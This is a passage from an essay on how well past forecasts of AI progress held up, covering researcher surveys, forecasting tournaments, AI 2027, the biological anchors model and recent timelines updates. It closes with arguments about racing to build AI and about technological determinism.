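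Alexander suggests that both results arose because people say "about six years" for anything that sounds moderately hard. People who do this will give later dates each time they are asked. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the typical milestone date moved three years later, about half the shift expected if people had kept giving the same number of years. The same habit would make forecasts seem accurate in 2016 but too late in 2022, when many moderately hard tasks were months away.

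The date by which survey respondents expected general AI hardly changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in about one year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a late-2019 survey whose respondents gave a 50 percent chance of general AI by 2060, and respondents to the 2022 survey gave the same date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, in which the date was 2047.

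The dates for particular tasks barely changed over the same year. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, researchers moved 21 earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. These small changes make it hard to explain why the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved by 13 years. Researchers may have been reacting to a general impression that AI was progressing quickly.

Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 some respondents named the year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50 percent chance of arriving, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the probability that it would arrive by fixed years, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of every occupation, a nearly identical event, the answer was 2116. The 13-year shift was probably real, since both surveys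 used the same mix of wordings, but it is smaller than the effect of changing the question.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI. Even if the respondents were optimistic, they underestimated what AI would do within months.

### The forecasts that missed by decades

The largest errors in these surveys were about mathematics.

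| Date | Forecasters | What AI would do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Machine learning researchers | Prove theorems fit for the top journals | 2066 |
| 2022 | Machine learning researchers | The same | 2037 |
| 2023 | Machine learning researchers | The same | 2045 |
| 2023 | Machine learning researchers | Solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 |
| December 2024 | More than 1,000 AI researchers | The same | About 2054 |
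| 2025 | Panel of AI experts | Solve a Millennium Prize problem or help to solve one | 60% chance by 2040 |

The 2025 figure comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. The figures for 2016 and 2022 are medians, while those for 2023 come from averaged curves, so small differences between them mean little.

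In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI, that solves the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared these results with forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. He had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. He had also expected a wide gap between AI answering hard questions with known answers and AI having new ideas, but the gap turned out to be small. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, with predicting the progress in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called that forecast "pure fantasy".

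It helps to measure the size of a forecast's error. In 2024 another forecaster, Aidan McLau, gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. The forum post *2025 in AI predictions* correctly marks this as false, but McLau's date was nine months too early, while the median researcher's was about 28 years too late.

### Forecasts registered in 2021 and 2022

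Survey respondents spend a few minutes on their forecasts and face no penalty for being wrong. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, used a stricter method, offering skilled forecasters prizes through the platform Hypermind for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of competition math problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level.

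The forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9 percent to 12.7 percent by 30 June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt 2022) reported that it reached 50.3 percent. For MMLU, the forecasters expected 57.1 percent, and the result was 68 percent. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast at recognizing actions in video, but somewhat slower at classifying images altered to fool the network.

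Google published the MATH result, from its Minerva model, on the day of the deadline. One day earlier, the best score would have been about 7 percent and the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high, so the size of the miss depended on luck. However, Steinhardt had also paid another respected group, Samotsvety, to forecast the MATH score in 2026, and the 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

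Some forecasts were more accurate in the second year. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own predictions for the following June. The MATH result, 69.6 percent, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he slightly overestimated MATH and underestimated MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well, while Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt suggests that experts do better when they write down numbers and have a reason to care about them. He based this on only two results, and when the forecasts were made, everyone had just seen from Minerva how fast scores could rise.

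The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI or other risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of forecasting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to four AI results that later happened.

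| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so the table shows something closer to one large mistake than to four. Had the results been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about a one in 30,000 chance of all four occurring. Across all 38 questions settled so far, which include climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

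### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters did best in a survey about the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed the answers of 421 people. Most had found the survey through a newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Before | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
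| RE-Bench (machine learning engineering; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

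The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2 to 24 percent around the time of the survey. The revenue forecast started from a figure that was months out of date. Even with the correct figure, growth of two to three times a year would have given at most about $19 billion, far below actual revenue. Respondents who expected general AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others but were no more accurate.

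Experts' longer-range forecasts for the same mathematics test, FrontierMath, were less accurate. Experts on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave even odds that AI would score 55 percent by 2027 and 75 percent by 2030, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). AI had reached 94 percent by September 2026. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, had forecast a score of 32 percent for the end of 2026, but AI passed that level before the end of 2025.

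In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to finish with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time an expert needs. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Todd writes that AI reached three hours in April.

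Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often made forecasts that fell between the old trend and the new one. He had also expected low scores to grow by addition, when on many benchmarks early scores grow by multiplication. On those benchmarks, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is equivalent to a later rise from 10 to 20, rather than from 10 to 12.

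*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. The scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI that automates its own research and becomes superintelligent, and it includes many quantitative predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that progress on those measures had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. At that rate, eight months of predicted progress takes about a year. By July, with more data, their estimate was about 75 percent.

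AI 2027 predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The overall estimate, that progress ran at 75 percent of the predicted pace, depends on the method, because averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75 percent in February too. The forecasters also graded their own predictions, though they published their spreadsheet. Because their scenario was a fast one, progress at 75 percent of its pace still means that they came much closer to what happened than most experts did.

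### The records of people said to have been right

A few people have a reputation for having seen all this coming. Their misses are less well known.

| Person | What came true | What did not, or has not yet |
|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | Affordable computers reached his estimate of the brain's power in the 2020s, as he forecast in 1998 | He expected general-purpose robots to be in wide use by about 2010 |
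| Ray Kurzweil | In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 2000 | Volunteers who checked his 1999 predictions for 2019 judged more than half of them plainly false |
| Shane Legg | From 2011 he gave human-level AI about a 50 percent chance by 2028, when that was an unusual view | He thought 2025 the likeliest single year, and it passed without human-level AI |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | In 2021 he described chatbots with mass use, models that reason at length, and AI assistants in 2026 | He expected a flood of AI propaganda, an end to the chip shortage, and agents trained on games |

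Legg's forecast stands out because he has kept to it. In 2025 he remarked that it now meant a 50 percent chance within three years. Keeping to a date is more impressive than pushing it back, but nobody can score the forecast before 2028, and a single 50 percent forecast can't be clearly right or wrong.

Kokotajlo's essay "What 2026 Looks Like" is the most detailed of these records, and he wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT. He reviewed it with the editor Clara Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. For 2023, he predicted training runs that cost over $100 million and enough revenue to pay for them. He also predicted an American fight with China over chips, but it came two years earlier than he expected. For 2025, he wrote that making models bigger would no longer be the exciting part. Developers would instead let them work longer before answering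 and organize them in "bureaucracies", in which one copy checks another's work.

Kokotajlo says he made these forecasts by asking what the obvious next step would be, and that he was somewhat lucky with the exact years. His largest miss was a political forecast that AI would split the internet into separate systems for rival ideologies by 2026, with far more propaganda and censorship. He now says he was probably wrong, but that nobody outside the bot farms can measure the effect well. He also expected developers to train language models on games such as Diplomacy. That turned out to be the wrong route to agents, and developers used programming, mathematics and web research problems instead.

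Collier calls the predictions in Kokotajlo's essay "frighteningly accurate", which seems fair for the ones about technology. Sutskever's 2017 email named sensible goals but predicted most of them too early. Kokotajlo had four more years of evidence, including GPT-3, and his dates were much better.

### Which way the errors run

Well-known predictions by individuals still tend to be too optimistic. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* rates both as false or mostly false, and finds that predictions about 2025 generally overestimated AI. It also notes that people who expect little to happen seldom announce it. Todd found that company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, but only slightly. Events they promised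 within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

The annual State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Many of the misses came true after their deadlines, such as the 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion to train a single model within a year. The forecasts were most accurate about what companies would build and adopt, and much less accurate about hardware, investment and geopolitics.

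The direction of the error also depends on what people are forecasting. An Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. So a general tendency to doubt technology does not explain their low forecasts for AI.

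The Forecasting Research Institute compared the participants with two formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. On the questions settled so far, individual forecasters did not beat either formula. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend formula. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. However, a trend line would not have predicted Minerva's jump from 7 to 50 percent on MATH.

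When forecasts of capability benchmarks since 2021 have been wrong, they have usually been too low, with a few exceptions such as SWE-bench Verified. Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory have been more mixed. Forecasters greatly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern, but most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026.

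## How do inevitability stories change today's AI timelines?

People who think insiders foresaw the last fifteen years of AI progress may predict the next few by asking what those insiders expect now. Others remember AI mostly for its broken promises and may assume that this boom will also fade. Either shortcut can make a timeline wrong by many years, and both tend to make forecasters overconfident.

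The effect of these stories on real forecasts is inferred from the hindsight experiments and from forecasts that openly cite the past. Researchers could easily test it directly by giving one group of forecasters a history of AI in which each success leads to the next, giving another group the same history with the failed projects and missed dates included, and asking both for timelines.

### Trusting whoever was right last time

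Suppose 200 people each make a bold forecast about AI. Five of them have real insight and each have a 60 percent chance of being right. The other 195 each have a 5 percent chance of being right by luck. On average, 3 insightful people and about 10 lucky ones will be right, so someone who was right has only about a 24 percent chance of having real insight. More information about that person can change this probability a lot.

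| Record | Probability of insight |
|---|---|
| One hit | 24% |
| One hit and one miss | 11% |
| Two independent hits | 79% |
| Three independent hits | 98% |

Popular histories usually leave out forecasters' misses, so readers may give someone a 24 percent chance of being insightful when it should be 11 percent. Also, three correct predictions that all follow from one belief, such as that language models will keep improving, count for little more than one. If insightful forecasters give a convincing explanation in advance three times as often as lucky ones, one hit with such an explanation raises the probability of insight to 48 percent.

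These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how common insight is. If 50 of the 200 people had it, a single correct forecast would make it 80 percent likely that the forecaster was one of them. So the calculation is a reason to ask how many other people were guessing, but not to ignore track records.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed its scenario, along with trend extrapolations, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. Scott Alexander began his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* with Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, writing that someone who missed its publication date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". He also mentioned that another member of the team, Eli Lifland, ranks first in a forecasting programme run by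 the research organization RAND. A ranking like that is harder to get by luck than one famous correct forecast, because it counts many questions, including the ones a forecaster got wrong.

Kokotajlo's record is better than most, since he made many dated predictions and explained how each year would lead to the next. But a large share of his correct predictions depend on the same belief about language models, and most are about technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people like Kokotajlo earned their reputations by taking straight lines on graphs seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. That method works much worse for politics, economics and culture, which Nardo thinks will increasingly decide how AI develops. If so, Kokotajlo's record is a good reason to listen to him about model capabilities, but a weaker reason to trust a date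 that also depends on whether governments intervene.

### The next breakthroughs look as easy as the last

Once people know how a problem was solved, the solution tends to look like the obvious next step. The transformer now looks like a natural replacement for recurrent networks, although Brockman left it out when he listed the field's main achievements in January 2018. A forecaster who forgets that such advances were not obvious at the time may be too sure of advances that nobody has made yet.

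Suppose reaching AGI within five years requires three more advances. If each has a 90 percent chance of arriving in time and they are independent, the chance of getting all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 percent. At 60 percent each, it is 22 percent. A forecaster who has just read a history that makes past advances look inevitable could easily estimate 90 percent where 60 was right, and end up with a forecast more than three times too high.

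The same arithmetic can also make a forecast too low. Almost anything looks unlikely if you divide it into enough steps and treat every step as essential. There is often more than one way to complete a step. For example, state-space models may be an alternative to the transformer. If each of the three advances has two independent routes, and each route has a 60 percent chance of working, then each advance has an 84 percent chance and all three together have a 59 percent chance. The steps may also succeed or fail together. If AI systems become good enough at research to find one of the missing ideas, they will probably help with the other two.

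Since nobody knows how many steps are left, a sensible forecast should cover a wide range of dates. Carlini (2024), a machine learning researcher, wrote in *You should forecast the future of AI* that many people he spoke with were very confident about where AI was going, but would have been equally confident and completely wrong five years earlier. He drew up about 30 questions so that people could test themselves. For half of them, readers give a range that they are 90 percent sure will contain the answer. If many more than one in ten answers fall outside, their ranges were too narrow.

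Carlini also offered to email participants their own answers every January from 2026 to 2030. That is an easy remedy for the memory problem that Fischhoff and Beyth found, because people who see their old answers can't persuade themselves that they half expected the result.

### Which trend to extend

Forecasters have to choose which trend to extend. In 2017, progress looked most impressive in game-playing programs, so OpenAI's leaders bet on self-play rather than language models.

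In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a series of essays. He estimated that the compute used in training was growing roughly threefold a year and that better algorithms added about as much again, so that together they made training about ten times as effective every year. He called a third source of progress "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use more of the ability it already has, such as access to tools or time to think before answering.

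Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 with a preschooler and GPT-4 with a smart high school student. The two models came out four years apart, so he expected another jump of that size by 2027, and thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by then.

The comparison with schoolchildren is the weakest part of this argument. It has only a few data points, and Aschenbrenner chose the GPT series after it had succeeded. Children also learn to do many things that GPT-4 couldn't. "Unhobbling" has no unit, so it is hard to say how much of it he predicted. But he was right to include it, because most of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 came after pre-training.

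His basic trend also deserves more credit than one that somebody finds in old data today, because he wrote it down in 2024, when it could still have failed. A trend that continues after publication has passed a test that a trend chosen to fit past data has not.

#### Biological anchors

The best example of a careful extrapolation with a wrong input is the biological anchors model that Ajeya Cotra produced for Open Philanthropy in 2020. It estimates when people will be able to afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains the method, which has four main steps:

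1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does. Cotra's central figure was about 10¹⁵ operations a second.
2. Estimate how much compute it would take to train a neural network of similar power with the methods of 2020.
3. Reduce that figure for each later year, because better algorithms will make training more efficient.
4. Forecast how much compute a developer will be able to buy each year, and find when it is enough.

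Cotra was extremely uncertain how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so she combined several estimates. One started from the computation a brain does while a person grows up, and another from all the computation that animals' nervous systems did over the course of evolution. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

In February 2026 Alexander reassessed the model in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He found that its premises had held up impressively but its conclusion was twenty years too late. Cotra had been right that compute would keep growing at about the same rate and would largely drive progress. Her main mistake, in step 3, was assuming that better algorithms would halve the compute required only every two to three years.

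In a simplified version of the model, the assumed rate of algorithmic progress can change the forecast by 15 years. Suppose the goal takes ten billion times as much compute as GPT-3 did, using 2020 methods, and the largest training run doubles in size every year. If better algorithms halve the compute required every two and a half years, the largest run will be big enough after about 24 years, in 2044. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for recent models, that happens after about 9 years, in 2029. The sixfold figure is very uncertain, but even a threefold yearly improvement would bring the date forward to 2033.

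The only study available to Cotra measured progress in image recognition, where the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months, and she rounded the rate down. Some readers have suspected that social pressure kept her from publishing a date that would have sounded absurd in 2020. This is hard to rule out because many choices in the model could have changed the result. But using the study's own rate would still have given a much later date than most forecasters now expect.

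Transformative AI has not arrived, so when Alexander wrote "twenty years too late", he was comparing Cotra's forecast with newer ones. The newer forecasts have more evidence behind them, but they could also be wrong.

Cotra's case shows how an inevitability story can make timelines too long. In the usual version, neural networks succeeded because computers got faster, so algorithms look like a minor factor. There is no evidence that this story influenced Cotra, whose low figure had a more ordinary explanation, but it would make such a figure look reasonable to anyone who checked her work.

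### Discounting a trend because earlier ones failed

People who remember AI's failures can make the opposite mistake by dismissing every new upward trend as another empty promise. The field has had at least two slumps, and its pioneers promised human-level machines by the 1980s.

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), criticizes this habit as "exponential blindness" in FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026). He recalls that it was still normal to dismiss language models when ChatGPT appeared. His main example concerns METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can finish reliably, based on how long they take a skilled person. This length had been doubling every five to seven months. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the growth was an S-curve about to flatten. On the day their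 paper came out, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential trend.

Hammond says this effectively debunked the paper. It did refute the claim that the curve was about to flatten, but it couldn't show that the curve never will. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 5 percent of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 95 percent of its initial value, which is too close to a true exponential to tell apart using noisy test results. Forecasters therefore can't locate the ceiling from the data until growth has slowed noticeably. Someone who expects a slowdown by a certain date needs a reason from outside the curve, such as a shortage of chips or data.

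*Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (Brooks, 2026) uses the history of steam power to argue that neural networks and reinforcement learning may stop being the best answer to new problems. Steam engines first pumped water out of coal mines on a large scale in 1712. More than fifty years later, a better design could drive factory machinery, and by about 1838 engines were efficient enough for profitable trade across oceans. The steam turbine followed in 1884 and still generates much of the world's electricity. But steam lost the competition to power cars around 1900, and it was never suitable for aeroplanes. Brooks concludes that AI researchers should already be working on successors to today's methods.

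This is good advice for a research funder, but it is little help in predicting dates, as Brooks admits. Someone who made the same argument against steam in 1838 would have been about sixty years early. The end of steam's dominance also didn't slow technology down, because petrol engines and electric motors took over. If something better replaces neural networks, AGI could come sooner.

Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, compares AI forecasts with the population forecasts of the 1970s. Paul Ehrlich predicted that the world would run out of food in that decade, and charts and numbers from a computer simulation called World3 lent authority to similar fears. The comparison is a useful warning that a precise graph can rest on a bad assumption. As evidence about AI, though, it has the same selection problem as stories about successful prophets. Recht picked an exponential forecast that failed,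 but someone else could pick the number of transistors on a chip, which kept doubling for decades while experts repeatedly predicted that the doubling would stop.

The recent record gives little support for discounting AI forecasts across the board. Todd found that almost everyone who forecast AI progress over the past 18 months expected too little. But moving every date earlier would also be a mistake, because many forecasters have already adjusted. Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023, which he made after seeing how badly the previous year's had missed, were about right.

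### Changes of mind that people can see coming

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a related error in his 2023 essay "Predictable updating about AI risk". He noticed that many people accept arguments about powerful AI in the abstract but expect to take them much more seriously once such systems are in front of them. He argued that if they expect to become more worried, they should be more worried now. He was writing about danger, but the same reasoning applies to timelines.

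Under a basic rule of probability, a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2032 and thinks there is an even chance that an AI will make an important scientific discovery by itself next year. If it does, they will raise their estimate to 60 percent, and if it doesn't, they will lower it to 10 percent. The average of 60 and 10 is 35, so their estimate of 20 percent contradicts their other beliefs.

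Remembering past failures encourages this mistake, because waiting for proof feels prudent after so many false alarms. Hindsight bias then hides the mistake. Someone who has been surprised by AI's speed four times but remembers half expecting it each time won't notice that they keep underestimating it.

The rule applies to probabilities, not median dates, and several changes in the same direction can happen by chance. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its predicted dates later, and it has since moved them earlier three times. Its first milestone is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's timelines became slightly shorter in August and much shorter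 in November. Three moves in a row don't prove that the group was too cautious, but they give it a reason to ask whether it can already predict the direction of the next one.

### What the newest forecasts rest on

The November forecast depends mostly on recent measurements. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from a METR report which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup between 1.3 and 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

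The group then used several methods to estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend how much faster staff say AI makes their work | Mid-2028 |
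| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each further gain in general ability | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

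The group's five methods don't rely on an inevitability story, in which AI must arrive soon because insiders were right before. But the methods are less independent of each other than they look, because they all assume that a short recent trend will continue or accelerate, and much of the data comes from Anthropic and its staff. If employees overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates will be too early.

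The forecast also shows understated uncertainty. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November. Either something very unlikely happened, the model was wrong, or METR's estimate is too high. A forecaster who trusted the model would have been only partly persuaded by METR's estimate. If METR's report was twenty times as likely with a real speed-up of this size as without one, a 4 percent chance would rise to about 45 percent, and a smaller speed-up would still be more likely than not. Lifland and colleagues instead suspect that the model was wrong, and were still working out why when they published.

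The choice of trend matters even when there is plenty of current data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's task lengths with internal measurements from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as those Google measured. If both lengths doubled every six months, a 33-fold gap would mean that real work was about two and a half years behind the benchmark. Naam found that OpenAI's internal figure was growing more slowly than the extrapolations, so the gap was widening.

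In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had already written that it was unclear what task length would correspond to fully automated programming, or whether any would. They preferred to measure how much AI speeds up programmers and extrapolate the part of that speedup above 1. For example, if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, that part is 0.5. If that part doubles every six months, programmers will be twice as fast after six months and three times as fast after a year. This method avoids Naam's objection because it concerns real work, but it makes the forecast depend more on employees' reports.

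On the same day as the November forecast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published a very different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They give no date for AGI. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organizations will limit how fast society changes. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone also finds better ways to test drugs.

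*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, draws on history, citing electricity and the internet as technologies that transformed the world and were still "normal". Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors. Unlike a motor, though, an AI that can do office work may be able to help a company adopt it. AI companies' revenue has also grown much faster than forecasters expected, so at least some customers are adapting quickly. The precedents show that delays in adoption are common, but not how long the next one will be.

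The part of the argument most relevant to timelines uses present evidence. Kapoor and colleagues think AI is improving much faster at tasks with easily checked answers than at open-ended ones. They had AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers clearly rejected them. This is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's model, where AI typically had the research judgment of an average researcher at a leading company by September 2026 in the runs that match METR's estimate. Both results could still be right, because choosing good experiments within a company's existing programme is easier than producing a publishable paper alone, and reviewers reject plenty of papers by people. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models. A superhuman researcher in 2027 will look much more plausible if the agents' papers soon begin to pass, but the dates in the November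 forecast are probably too early if reviewers keep rejecting the papers while benchmark scores climb.

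## How do inevitability stories change arguments about AI safety and policy?

People also base arguments about what to do about AI on claims about its history that are weaker than they sound. Some argue that careful people should build AI because nobody can stop it. Others trust someone's judgment about safety because that person was early to expect large language models. Critics and defenders of early safety research disagree about what it predicted, and therefore about how worried to be now.

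### If someone will build it anyway

On 25 May 2015, less than seven months before OpenAI launched, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop people from building AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

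Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI, whatever we do.
2. If we stay out, a less careful group will probably build it first.
3. If we join, we have a real chance of being first, and we will take more care.
4. Our joining won't make the competition much more dangerous.
5. So we should build it.

Altman didn't discuss in his email whether a new competitor would make things more dangerous, and later emails give some reason to worry that it would. The founders meant OpenAI to be a safer laboratory, but within three months of its launch it was in a bidding war for researchers. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his researchers large counteroffers, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016, Musk wrote that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or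 "get whipped by Deepmind".

Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of disaster is 20 percent if the less careful laboratory builds powerful AI first and 10 percent if the careful one does. If the careful laboratory joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20 to 15 percent. But if competition makes both laboratories hurry and raises each risk by half, to 30 and 15 percent, the overall risk is 22.5 percent, and the careful laboratory should have stayed out.

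Altman's claim that nobody could stop AI also had little history behind it, because no major government had tried by 2015. Even if powerful AI was certain to arrive eventually, its date could change. OpenAI may have brought a model like GPT-3 forward by a few years, which safety researchers could have used. Altman evidently thought some control was possible, because he promised in the same email to support all regulation. A month later he was planning a letter about the constraints the world needed, to be published once the new laboratory was under way.

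### The case for technological determinism

Strong technological determinism is the view that technology follows a largely fixed course whatever people want. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, defend this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, regardless of what anyone chooses now.

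Barnett and colleagues draw much of their evidence from inventions that people made separately. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Isolated societies also arrived at similar solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials, as Spain did. Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that the compute needed to train GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later.

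Like the multiple discoveries that Ogburn and Thomas listed, these examples are better evidence about whether an invention will come than about when, especially because the essay picks cases where two people finished at about the same time or where the wait was short. A rich laboratory could probably have paid for a network like AlexNet about ten years before anyone built one. Inventing something also doesn't mean that people will use it. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, the entrepreneur Luke Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but not on carts.

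The essay is strongest when it addresses the obvious counterexamples. Countries can restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Barnett and colleagues conclude that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. They expect AI to offer such an advantage because it could in principle do any task.

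Drago calls this unfalsifiable. If people give up a technology, a determinist can always reply that its advantage can't have been decisive. This is a fair objection to the essay as written, but someone could make the rule testable. Judges could read what people said about a technology when it was new, rate how large and quick its advantage looked, and only then learn whether anyone had stopped it.

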